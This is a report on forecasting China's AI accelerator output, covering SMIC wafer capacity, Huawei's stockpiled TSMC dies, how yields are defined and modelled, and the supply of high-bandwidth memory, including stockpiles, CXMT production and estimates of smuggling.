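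Estimates of the number of Ascend dies from these lines differ even more. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs, which use two dies each, and almost 500,000 of the older 910Bs, which use one. J.P. Morgan estimated that Huawei would get 600,000 to 650,000 dies from Chinese factories, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*.

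The main change in 2026 was that factories outside SMIC began to matter. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, can reportedly make 7-nanometer chips, and heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month by the end of the year.

Huawei's own factories are the largest unknown. In 2025, SemiAnalysis cited reports that their combined production could exceed SMIC's in 2026. A few months later, Nikkei Asia reported much more modest progress. PengXinWei, a Huawei-linked company, was running research and pilot lines, and Dongguan Guangmao, another, was still aiming to make chips more advanced than 10 nanometers. ChinaTechNews' *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* (2026) relays claims that Huawei controls at least 11 factories through state-owned fronts, which Huawei denies. Some of these would make memory, and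 the number of factories is a poor guide to wafer output. American Affairs, a US policy journal, argues that unlisted companies and selective leaks make China's progress harder to judge.

### The dies that TSMC made

In a teardown, engineers open a chip, photograph its layout and examine thin slices of it under an electron microscope. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compares a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, with one made by TSMC. SMIC made the Kirin on N+3, its newest 7-nanometer process. The two processes pack transistors about equally densely, but their structures differ. The rows of transistors are 228 nanometers high on SMIC's chip and 240 on TSMC's. SMIC also places some electrical contacts directly over the working part of the transistor, while TSMC places them to the side. Engineers can use such differences to identify the factory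 that made a chip.

However, a few samples may not represent a whole product. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory in some phones of one model and Samsung memory in others. A teardown also can't show how many chips were made. TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* covers an early 7-nanometer SMIC chip from a Bitcoin-mining machine. The chip proved that SMIC had the process, but not that it could make large dies in large numbers.

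The most consequential teardown, of Huawei's Ascend 910C, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, Epoch AI reports, although US rules barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers from TSMC in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way, and calls the stockpile a "die bank".

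These dies make Huawei's shipments a poor measure of Chinese manufacturing. SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Together these chips contain between 2 million and 2.2 million dies. Even if a fifth of the packages had failed, the TSMC dies alone could have supplied every chip. SMIC did make some of the dies, but the shipment total would look the same if it had made none. The Decoder, a German technology site reporting on SemiAnalysis' work, also describes the shipment figures as misleading because of the stockpile.

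At the 80 dies per wafer and 47 percent yield in Grunewald's forecast, SMIC would need about 77,000 wafers, or 6,400 a month for a year, to produce 2.9 million good dies. An analyst who mistook the TSMC dies for Chinese ones would therefore have credited SMIC with nearly as much output as Morgan Stanley's entire estimate for 2025.

Shipment figures can also understate SMIC's capacity. If SMIC made 2.5 million dies in 2025, as SemiAnalysis expected, many of them went into storage for lack of memory and are missing from those figures. Huawei's own projections for 2025 and 2026 don't measure annual production because they include dies in inventory, according to a press report republished by the IEEE Communications Society. SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its remaining foreign parts in 2026. Ascend shipments should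 therefore be a better guide to what Chinese factories can make from 2027 onward.

SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei still gets its network switch chips and server processors from TSMC, again through shell companies. If Huawei lost that supply, it would have to move production to SMIC, which would leave fewer wafers for Ascends.

### Other customers on the same lines

SMIC's total advanced capacity is only an upper limit on Huawei's AI chip output, because the same lines also make phone processors and other companies' AI chips. The Kirin 9030 phone processor measures about 140 square millimeters, so roughly 450 fit on a wafer. If 70 percent of them work, the rate Epoch AI assumes for the similar Kirin 9020, 30 million phones a year take about 8,000 wafers a month. That is about a sixth of SMIC's advanced capacity if the total is 50,000 wafers a month, and two-fifths if it is 20,000.

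SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that Ascends received a fairly small share of SMIC's capacity because small phone chips made better business sense, but that this could change quickly. It doesn't take a large share to make many Ascends. SemiAnalysis wrote that 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions" of dies per month, which is too high. With Grunewald's assumptions, they would produce about 750,000 a month, or 9 million a year, which is still enough for 4.5 million 910Cs before packaging losses.

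Chinese central and local authorities help decide how much wafer capacity each chip designer receives, according to Nikkei Asia's sources. Huawei gets the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, the server maker Sugon and smaller designers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this capacity a more immediate constraint on China than its ability to design chips. SemiAnalysis had forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Huawei's Ascend chips by the end of 2025. Both can be right, because Huawei may have more dies than it can use while a designer with less government support has too few.

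Cambricon is the best case to watch. It aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, while J.P. Morgan expected SMIC to supply it with 300,000 to 350,000 large ones, up from no more than 30,000 in 2025. TrendForce warned in *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) that competition for SMIC's N+2 process, the predecessor of N+3, could sharply limit the increase. James, a technology journalist, argues that if Cambricon comes close to its goal, it will prove that N+2 can sustain much larger volumes than outsiders believe. A shortfall would be harder to interpret, because it could result from poor yields, a shortage of memory or a decision to give the wafers to Huawei.

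### Eight months from wafer to chip

J.P. Morgan estimated that an Ascend 910C takes eight months to make, with six for processing the wafer and two for packaging and assembly. TSMC takes about three months to process a wafer and another one to two for packaging, or four to five in total. The usual comparison of eight months with three overstates the gap because it leaves out TSMC's packaging time.

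Repeated exposures with older lithography machines can't fully explain why SMIC is so slow. 3DTested points out that TSMC also used only DUV machines for its first 7-nanometer chips and was not nearly as slow. SMIC may have too few of the better machines, or run a less efficient factory.

Because of this delay, much of the chip output in a one-year forecast is already settled when the year begins. Chips that Huawei finishes in 2027 will come from wafers that SMIC starts between May 2026 and April 2027. A production line that opens in May 2027 will add no finished chips until 2028.

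Suppose SMIC's capacity rises in a straight line from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 at the end of 2026 and 80,000 at the end of 2027. Multiplying the last figure by 12 gives 960,000 wafers for 2027, but only about 690,000, or 28 percent fewer, would be started in time to become finished chips that year. With a five-month cycle, the length Epoch AI uses for memory wafers, the number would be about 745,000. The length of the cycle matters less here than for CXMT's memory because SMIC's capacity is growing much more slowly.

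Dies already in storage need only two months of packaging and assembly, so a large shipment of memory could raise Huawei's output within a quarter.

### When processor dies would run short

Even if the low estimate of 20,000 wafers a month is right, memory would be scarcer than wafers. If Huawei gets 75 percent of those wafers and uses half of its share for AI, as Grunewald assumed, it would have enough dies for about 1.7 million 910Cs a year before packaging losses. His high estimate of the memory supply for 2026 is enough for only 875,000.

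J.P. Morgan, by contrast, expected Huawei to receive 800,000 to 850,000 large dies from Chinese factories in 2026, enough for 400,000 to 425,000 910Cs. Memory would still be scarcer in Grunewald's low case, which supports 250,000 chips, but in his high case Huawei would run out of new dies first. The bank may have thought that SMIC could not make more, or that Huawei would not order dies it had no memory for. According to SemiAnalysis, China's negotiators asked Washington in 2025 to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, which suggests they saw memory as the problem.

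Chips that need no HBM could change this. About 140 of the Ascend 950's smaller dies fit on a wafer. With a die yield of 47 percent, a packaging yield of 70 percent and two dies per chip, 7,500 wafers a month would be enough for about 2 million 950s a year, and the 22,500 in Grunewald's forecast would be enough for about 6 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just over 1 million 950s in 2026. If Huawei doubled that number by using the slower memory that Chinese firms can already supply, it would need all of SMIC's capacity under the low estimate, but only about a third under the high one.

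Huawei's output in 2026 will not show which estimate of SMIC's capacity is right. At the same yields, the 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's count would take only about 6,600 wafers a month, even if Huawei used no stored dies. SMIC could supply that many whether its total capacity is 20,000 wafers a month or 60,000.

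## Yields: what a reported percentage says about future output

The wafer calculations above assumed that about 47 percent of Ascend dies work. Published figures for the yield of SMIC's advanced chips run from 10 to 70 percent. They refer to different chips and dates, and sometimes to different production steps, so a forecaster has to know what each one measures before using it.

### Line, die and packaging yield

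Line yield is the share of wafers that reach the end of the production line. Broken wafers and badly processed batches lower it. Die yield is the share of dies on the finished wafers that pass their tests, and packaging yield is the share of assembled chips that work.

Suppose a factory starts 100 wafers with 80 large dies on each, and the three yields are 95, 40 and 75 percent. Then 95 wafers finish processing, with 7,600 dies on them. About 3,040 dies work, enough for 1,520 two-die chips, and 1,140 chips survive packaging. The original 8,000 dies could have made 4,000 chips, so the overall yield is 28.5 percent, the product of the three yields.

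This assumes that the packaging firm receives only dies that have passed their tests. If it paired untested dies at a die yield of 40 percent, both dies would work in only 16 percent of the pairs.

The main public figure for packaging yield comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank. Its industry sources estimated that roughly 75 percent of Ascend 910Cs survive packaging, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Epoch AI assumes 80 percent and Grunewald 70 percent.

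News reports often give a single "yield" without naming the production step it covers. If a reported 40 percent for the 910C covers the finished chip, and packaging yield is 75 percent, the die yield must be about 53 percent. A forecaster who took the 40 percent as die yield and then subtracted packaging losses would count those losses twice. A forecaster could make the same mistake with Huawei's production projections, which, according to IEEE ComSoc, already include the company's own yield estimates.

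### From a phone chip to an Ascend die

The simplest model of how yield falls with die size, the Poisson formula, treats fatal defects as scattered at random over the wafer:

Die yield = exp(−area × defect density)

Die area in square centimeters multiplied by defect density in defects per square centimeter is the average number of fatal defects per die. The formula gives the chance that a die has none.

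Epoch AI uses this relationship to compare Huawei's phone chips with its AI chips. It assumes that the Kirin 9020, a phone processor of 137 square millimeters, has a yield of 70 percent, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. At the same density, the yield would be about 35 percent for a die of 400 square millimeters, 18 percent for 666 and 12 percent for 800. A small change in that assumed yield has a large effect on the estimates for large dies. If the phone chip's yield were 80 percent, the 666-square-millimeter die would have a yield of about 34 percent instead of 18.

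Real defects tend to cluster, for example where a machine has scratched a wafer or left particles on one part of it. Several defects may then hit the same die and leave its neighbors intact. The negative binomial model allows for this:

Die yield = (1 + area × defect density ÷ α)^(−α)

A smaller α means more clustering, and as α becomes very large the result approaches the Poisson formula. With α set to 2, a 70 percent yield on a phone chip implies about 26 percent on the 666-square-millimeter die, compared with 18 percent under the Poisson formula. The choice of model therefore matters when a forecaster extrapolates from a phone chip to a die five times as large. It matters much less between the two sizes of Ascend die. A 40 percent yield at 666 square millimeters implies 58 percent at 400 under the Poisson formula and 55 percent with clustering.

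The Poisson formula can also convert a reported yield into a defect density. Reported yields for Ascend dies include 35, 40 and 65 percent, which average to the 47 percent in Grunewald's forecast. The table applies the formula to these three yields and to a 2024 figure of 20 percent.

| Yield of a 666 mm² die | Defects per cm² | Implied yield at 400 mm² | Implied yield at 137 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
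| 20 percent | 0.24 | 38 percent | 72 percent |
| 35 percent | 0.16 | 53 percent | 81 percent |
| 40 percent | 0.14 | 58 percent | 83 percent |
| 65 percent | 0.065 | 77 percent | 92 percent |

The 35 percent figure implies a defect density 2.4 times as high as the 65 percent figure does. If both figures count the same thing, they can't both describe the same process at the same time. Epoch AI's assumption about the phone chip fits the 20 percent figure much better than it fits the later figures.

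### Where the percentages come from

The 10 percent figure dates from 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, attributed it to unnamed pundits and called it nonsense. Contacts in China had told them SMIC's defect density was about 0.14, roughly twice TSMC's on comparable and newer processes. They acknowledged this was hearsay, but added that the transistors looked clean under the microscope and the chips varied little from phone to phone.

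The Poisson formula gives another reason to doubt the 10 percent figure. If only a tenth of dies the size of the Kirin 9020 worked, about one in 70,000 Ascend dies would work. Even if defects were strongly clustered (α = 2), fewer than one in 100 would work, and SMIC could hardly have made Ascends at all.

Two separate reports in 2024 put yields of Huawei AI chips at 20 percent, one for the 910B and one for the 910C. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* traces the 910B figure to Chosun Biz, a Korean business daily, whose wording could mean that four out of five chips were unusable, or only that four out of five had some defect. The 910C figure comes from one person briefed on the results, whom Reuters cited in a November story carried by the Taipei Times (2024).

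Two days after the Reuters story, Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) put the 910B's yield at 50 percent. It gave no source beyond "reportedly", so this figure deserves less weight than the Reuters one.

The 40 percent figure is somewhat better supported. In February 2025 the Financial Times cited two people with knowledge of the matter as putting the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips at close to 40 percent, up from 20 percent about a year earlier. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C Chip Reportedly Achieves Yield Rates Equal To NVIDIA H100* quotes the passage. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, add from the same report that the Ascend line had become profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for a 60 percent yield. Both articles repeat the Financial Times report, so they count as one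 source.

The Japanese bank Mizuho estimated SMIC's yield at about 30 percent in 2025, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Will Likely Sell Over 700000 Units Of Its Ascend 910 Series*. The passage reporting the estimate doesn't explain how the bank reached it. Wccftech also reported that Morgan Stanley halved its forecast of Chinese AI chip revenue because of SMIC's yields. Neither bank's view is a measurement, and both may rest partly on the same press reports.

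The highest reported yields are the least reliable. An online tipster claimed that SMIC's "5-nanometer" yield had reached 60 to 70 percent, and another tipster accused the first of inventing the figure, according to Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm Yields Between 60 And 70 Percent Claims Tipster*. A news report copied to the industry forum SemiWiki gave about 30 percent for the same generation, but that figure was a forecast made before full-scale production.

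None of these figures comes from SMIC or a named Huawei employee, and their sources may have something to gain. A Huawei insider might want to reassure customers, while a competitor or a supporter of tighter controls might prefer a low number.

### Why honest figures can still differ

AI chips contain many copies of the same processing core, so a designer can switch off a damaged core and sell the rest of the chip as a slower model. Tom's Hardware suspects that the 20 percent yield reported for the 910B is the share of chips that were perfect, and that many of the others were still usable.

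Counting partly disabled dies could raise a reported yield substantially. If 20 percent of dies have no defects, the Poisson model implies that another 32 percent have exactly one. If Huawei could work around the defect in all of those, 52 percent of the dies would be saleable, close to the 50 percent that Trivium China gave for the same chip. The true share would be lower because some defects will hit parts that every core needs, but the 20 and 50 percent figures need not conflict. Asia Financial, retelling the Reuters story, defined yield as the share of chips that come off the line "fully functional", which would exclude partly disabled ones.

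A die without a fatal defect can still fail because it runs too slowly or uses too much power. Parametric yield is the share of dies that meet the speed and power targets. Patel and colleagues considered it more important than the defect count but had no figure for it. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* reports that four out of five of Cambricon's dies miss their targets, including those that are too slow or use too much power. Cambricon could report a higher yield by lowering its speed target, without any improvement at SMIC.

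For the same reason, a defect density calculated from a total yield is an upper limit on the true density. The figure of 0.14 defects per square centimeter that Patel and colleagues heard in 2023 would give a yield of 39 percent for a 666-square-millimeter die, about what the Financial Times reported a year and a half later. If both figures were right and counted the same failures, SMIC made no progress between the two reports, and the 2024 reports of 20 percent would be hard to explain. More likely, the 2023 figure was too optimistic or left out parametric failures.

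Uncertainty about die size also makes reported yields harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware guessed that the 910B's main die was slightly larger than the original Ascend 910's, which was 456 square millimeters. Epoch AI gives 665 square millimeters for each die in the 910C. A 20 percent yield implies 0.35 defects per square centimeter at the smaller size and 0.24 at the larger.

### How yields improve with volume

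Engineers test wafers to find where dies fail, and they can trace the failures to a machine, a layer or a feature of the design. Testing more wafers gives them more evidence, so they can correct problems faster. Patel and colleagues compared Huawei's role at SMIC to Apple's at TSMC. In both cases, a large phone maker buys many small chips while a process is new, and designers of larger chips benefit later.

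Based on the Financial Times figures, raising the yield of a 666-square-millimeter die from 20 to 40 percent requires roughly 43 percent fewer defects per square centimeter. Going from 40 percent to Huawei's target of 60 requires a further cut of roughly 44 percent, to about 0.08 defects per square centimeter. The first step doubles the number of good dies and the second increases it by only half, but both require about the same proportional reduction in defects. The second step would also bring SMIC close to the defect level that Patel and colleagues gave for TSMC, where further progress may be slower.

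In its 2025 forecast, SemiAnalysis used yields and a rate of improvement that it considered conservative, and it thought SMIC would very likely do better. It treats higher yield as a substitute for more wafers. A rise in yield from 40 to 44 percent gives Huawei 10 percent more good dies, the same gain as a 10 percent larger wafer allocation.

Yields can also fall, and a forecast in which yield only rises leaves out such setbacks. Tom's Hardware relayed reports that a shortage of spare parts and maintenance engineers at SMIC led to more breakdowns and defective chips. A news report copied into an online forum, *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, attributes a loss of about 6 percent in SMIC's yield and production in the second quarter of 2025 to failures in equipment inspection. The forum copy is weak evidence for the exact number.

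A chipmaker that moves to a new process has to relearn at least some of what raised its yields on the old one. The Ascend yields reported above are all for the 910B and 910C, whose SMIC dies use the N+2 process, but Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 to use N+3. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3's finest wiring needs a more complicated sequence of patterning steps than TSMC's comparable process, and judged N+3 less mature. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* predicted low yields for data center chips on N+3 because these chips are much larger than phone chips. A second factory may also have to repeat some of the learning. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong at the government's direction, but a license does not guarantee that Hua Hong will match SMIC's yields.

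### The smaller dies of the Ascend 950

Huawei shrank each of the Ascend's two processor dies from about 665 square millimeters in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. Epoch AI infers that Huawei probably did this to protect its yield. The change is some evidence about Huawei's yields that doesn't depend on anonymous sources.

A wafer holds about 140 of the smaller dies or 80 of the larger ones, so Huawei would get 1.75 times as many working chips from the smaller design even if every die worked. Defects increase that ratio. At 0.26 defects per square centimeter, a wafer yields about 49 good small dies or 14 good large ones, a ratio of 3.5. At 0.065 defects per square centimeter, the ratio is only 2.1. Shrinking the die is therefore most attractive to a company that expects many defects.

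The 950 is also a slower chip, at about 0.5 H100e compared with 0.8 for the 910C. A wafer of 950s would still provide 2.2 times as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs at the higher defect density, and 1.3 times as much at the lower one. But these ratios assume that N+3 has the same defect density as N+2. If N+2 has 0.14 defects per square centimeter, the 950's advantage disappears once N+3 has about 0.25.

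The actual yield can't be inferred from the design. Huawei may also have wanted a chip that was cheaper or used less power. It would have settled the die size well before production began, so the choice reflects the yields it expected at the time.

Chipmakers often limit losses by combining several smaller dies in one package. At 0.14 defects per square centimeter, a factory must process about 2,400 square millimeters of silicon to get one working die of 800 square millimeters, but only about 1,400 to get two working dies of 400. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* argues that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese AI chips reasonable yields and large volumes. However, the package is more complicated and may fail more often.

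### Entering yield in a forecast

A forecaster should choose a range of defect densities for each process and use it to calculate the yield of each die. For example, a range of 0.06 to 0.26 gives yields of 18 to 67 percent for a die of 666 square millimeters and 35 to 79 percent for one of 400. This range covers all the Ascend figures in the table, but it is still a judgment about N+2. For N+3, the upper end should probably start higher and fall gradually as production grows.

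A simulation should use one random draw of defect density for all chips made on the same process. If each chip had its own draw, high and low values would partly cancel, and the total would look more certain than it is. Packaging yield needs a separate range. If the forecast counts chips with disabled cores as good, it should also lower the average performance per chip.

Whether die yield changes the forecast depends on wafer output and memory supply. With Grunewald's wafer assumptions and his high estimate of memory supply for 2026, yield could fall to about 8 percent before processors became scarcer than memory. With Nikkei Asia's figure of 20,000 advanced wafers a month and the same share for Ascends, Huawei would have a third as many dies, and the threshold would rise to 24 percent. A drop in yield from 40 to 20 percent would then shift the constraint from memory to processors.

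Yield matters more for chips that don't need HBM. To make 2 million Ascend 950s a year with a packaging yield of 70 percent, Huawei would need about 4,400 wafers a month if 77 percent of the dies worked, and about 9,600 if 35 percent did. Yield may matter most for Cambricon. If wafers limit its output, raising its yield from 20 to 40 percent would double the number of chips it could make.

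## High-bandwidth memory: stockpiles, Chinese production and prices

In 2026, Huawei had more working processor dies than it had HBM for, so better yields at SMIC would have given it few extra AI chips. Its output depended on the HBM stacks that Chinese firms had bought before the export rules changed, stacks that Chinese factories could make, smuggled stacks, and slower memory that could replace HBM.

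### Why HBM is hard to make

An HBM stack consists of several thin DRAM dies, now as many as 16, on top of a base die that passes data to and from the processor. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025), a ChinaTalk article, describes how the stacks are made. The manufacturer etches vertical holes a few thousandths of a millimeter wide through each DRAM die and fills them with metal so that signals can pass up and down the stack. It then bonds the dies without cracking or warping them, using a filler that lets heat escape. SK Hynix heats and joins all the dies in a stack at once, with a filler that it developed over years with one Japanese supplier. CXMT is reportedly copying the method but cannot buy that filler, because SK Hynix has an exclusive deal.

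The DRAM dies in HBM are harder to make than ordinary ones because they are larger and must perform better. CXMT's best DRAM process in 2025 was three generations behind the leaders'. Zakaria judged it adequate for HBM up to HBM3, which predates the current HBM3E and HBM4.

Losses also increase with stack height, because one badly bonded die ruins the whole stack, including the dies that worked. If each die has a 95.6 percent chance of bonding successfully, 70 percent of eight-die stacks work, 59 percent of twelve-die stacks and 49 percent of sixteen-die stacks.

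Three companies sell nearly all the world's HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took half the revenue, Samsung a third and Micron 18 percent, according to market research cited in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). The December 2024 rule cut Chinese buyers off from all three when CXMT had hardly begun to make HBM. Huawei was better supplied with processors, since it had a stock of TSMC dies and SMIC was already making more. HBM therefore became the binding constraint once stocks of foreign HBM began to run out.

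### The stockpile

The US Commerce Department announced the HBM controls on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. The press had warned of them for months. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million.

At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, or 1.3 million if a fifth of the packages fail. But Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got only 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which took about 7.6 million stacks, including those in failed packages. At the same failure rate, the remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

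This remainder is a small difference between two large estimates, so it is sensitive to both. It would be enough for only 150,000 910Cs if Huawei got 70 percent of the stacks instead of 80, and for 410,000 if it got 90 percent. Lowering the packaging yield from 80 to 70 percent would also reduce the remainder to about 150,000 910Cs, because Huawei would have already wasted more stacks and would waste more of the rest.

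SemiAnalysis expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it up during 2026. The size of the remaining stockpile is uncertain enough that either date is possible. On either forecast, the stockpile would contribute nothing in 2027, so extrapolating from Huawei's 2025 and 2026 output would extend a trend that depended on memory Huawei can't buy again in the same way.

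### CXMT's wafers, yields and incentives

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, but it uses very little of its capacity for HBM. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026) gives the following path.

| End of year | DRAM wafers a month | For HBM | HBM's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2 percent |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9 percent |
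| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13 percent |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20 percent |

The total for 2026 has some outside support from Citrini Research, whose model of the industry also gives about 350,000 wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. The HBM column is much less certain because it depends on what CXMT decides to make.

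CXMT has good commercial reasons to make less HBM than this. Wang and colleagues calculate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and that ordinary DRAM currently has much higher margins. Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026) reports that CXMT earned 77.6 billion yuan, about $11.6 billion, after a loss of 2.3 billion yuan a year earlier. Nearly all its sales are ordinary memory. The prospectus for its July share listing set out how it would spend 29.5 billion yuan and did not mention HBM.

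Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect rapid growth in HBM because they assume that the Chinese government will press CXMT to make it, so their figures for 2027 and 2028 are partly a forecast of government policy. If the government pushed harder, CXMT could make far more than they forecast. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that China could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers, although CXMT had not yet installed the equipment needed to convert its lines to HBM.

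Yield is the other large uncertainty. Wang and colleagues assume that 35 percent of CXMT's DRAM dies for eight-high HBM3 pass their tests and that 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. A twelve-high stack would lower the overall yield to about 20 percent if the success rate for stacking each die stayed the same. Reuters' sources put CXMT's yield on HBM3E at 20 to 30 percent and SK Hynix's at around 70 percent. The estimates for CXMT are close, though it isn't clear that the Reuters figure covers both steps. If it covers only the dies, a 70 percent assembly yield would lower CXMT's overall yield to between 14 and 21 percent.

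XMC, a subsidiary of the flash-memory maker YMTC, matters much less. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to be enough for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, with XMC supplying the memory for only about 30,000 of them. According to Citrini, as reported by Tom's Hardware, the government is pushing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with XMC and two other companies, JHICC and Swaysure. That could make the smaller firms more important later in the decade.

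### Two million stacks or seven million

Epoch AI's model helps test Grunewald's two figures for the 2026 supply, 2 million and 7 million stacks. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, 240,000 950DTs need 1.2 million stacks. Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, so the two companies would have to make about 1.55 million stacks in total.

Epoch AI divides its estimate by four to account for the production ramp and the time needed to make the stacks. Without that reduction, the same inputs would give about 6.2 million stacks. Different assumptions about timing alone could therefore explain most of the gap between forecasts of 2 million and 7 million stacks, even if the forecasters agree about CXMT's factory.

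The high figure of 7 million stacks is hard to reconcile with CXMT's projected wafer starts. If production ramps up linearly, only about 106,000 HBM wafers would start in time for chips finished in 2026. Epoch AI's result implies about 13 good stacks per wafer, so 7 million stacks would take more than 500,000 wafers. CXMT would start only 210,000 HBM wafers in all of 2026. Even with SK Hynix's yield, the 106,000 wafers would produce only about 4 million stacks.

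### What Chinese factories had made by late 2026

CXMT's progress in 2026 was slower than early reports suggested. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, citing the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz, reported that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 that year and had already sent samples to customers. The target was the first half of the year, but Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had not placed orders for mass production. In June, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-high HBM3 reliably and that they thought it increasingly likely to skip to HBM3E.

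At the end of August, Reuters' *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026) relayed that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities and planned to expand in 2027. Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were testing it. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this "risk production", the industry's term for trial runs made before a process is ready for volume orders. But in late October, Reuters reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production within the next two months. It added that one of CXMT's two HBM3E versions included changes to improve yields, and that in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E.

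These reports fit Downing's conclusion in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume. CXMT had samples and perhaps trial batches, but there is no good evidence of the million or more stacks that the 2026 forecasts required. Huawei's shipments are the main reason to doubt Downing's conclusion. The company says the 950DT uses a proprietary memory called HiZQ 2.0, but not who makes it. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to have custom HBM that does not follow the industry standard, so CXMT could be the supplier without selling a standard product to anyone else. Huawei could also be using foreign dies, or memory from one of the factories linked to it.

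A shortfall in Chinese HBM would lower the 2026 forecast only modestly. If none of the 240,000 950DTs were produced, Epoch AI's total would fall from 880,000 to about 760,000 H100e. A shortfall would matter much more in 2027, when the stockpile is gone. On the SemiAnalysis path, about 385,000 HBM wafers start in time for chips finished in 2027. Delaying the whole path by six months would reduce that to 235,000, and a one-year delay would reduce it by almost three-quarters, to 106,000.

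### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI estimates HBM smuggling from the accounts of CoAsia and Faraday, which it describes as Samsung distributors. Both publish revenue monthly, and analysts allege that sudden jumps came from selling restricted HBM to China. SemiAnalysis says the two companies supplied non-functional chips with attached HBM that buyers in China could remove.

The calculation treats revenue above each company's normal level as smuggling, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and assigns 80 percent of the memory to Huawei. Huawei's share is enough for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs, with 96 gigabytes each, in 2026. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, these chip counts correspond to about $450 million of excess revenue in 2025 and $180 million in 2026.

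A jump in a distributor's revenue is weak evidence of smuggling, particularly in this period. CXMT's average DRAM price rose 63 percent in the third quarter of 2025, 68 percent in the fourth and 57 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Wang and colleagues, and other makers' prices rose similarly. A distributor could have sold the same amount of legal memory each quarter and still reported a steep rise in revenue.

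The price per gigabyte is uncertain too. Chinese chipmakers pay several times the outside price for unofficial HBM, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). If the distributors charged $45 instead of $15, the same revenue would represent enough HBM for only 27,000 950DTs instead of 80,000. But if later middlemen added most of the markup, $15 could still be right for the distributors' own sales.

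Both problems would make the estimate too high. It could also be too low, because the method only detects sales by two companies, CoAsia and Faraday. SemiAnalysis believes this route closed after it exposed the trade, since the companies' revenue returned to normal, but it did not conclude that smuggling had ended. The companies' accounts would not show the HBM that, according to Wang and colleagues, reaches China through foreign offices and partner companies in third countries. Some of this HBM arrives in partly assembled modules, which the export rules do not treat as finished AI chips, and Chinese firms then move the memory to their own processors.

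Epoch AI calls its figures highly speculative and says they are better treated as a scenario than as an estimate. A forecaster could reasonably include one case with almost no smuggled memory and another with several times the amount in Epoch AI's scenario.

### Chips without HBM

Huawei's largest source of memory in 2026, HiBL 1.0, is probably not HBM. Huawei describes it as a proprietary form of HBM, but Epoch AI infers that it is closer to LPDDR. It gives the Ascend 950PR 128 gigabytes, as much as the 910C has, but only half the bandwidth. A purported photograph of the chip shows what look like memory modules too far from the processor dies for HBM. The timing also fits, since Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT made plenty of LPDDR and very little HBM. The memory could also be a custom design between the two.

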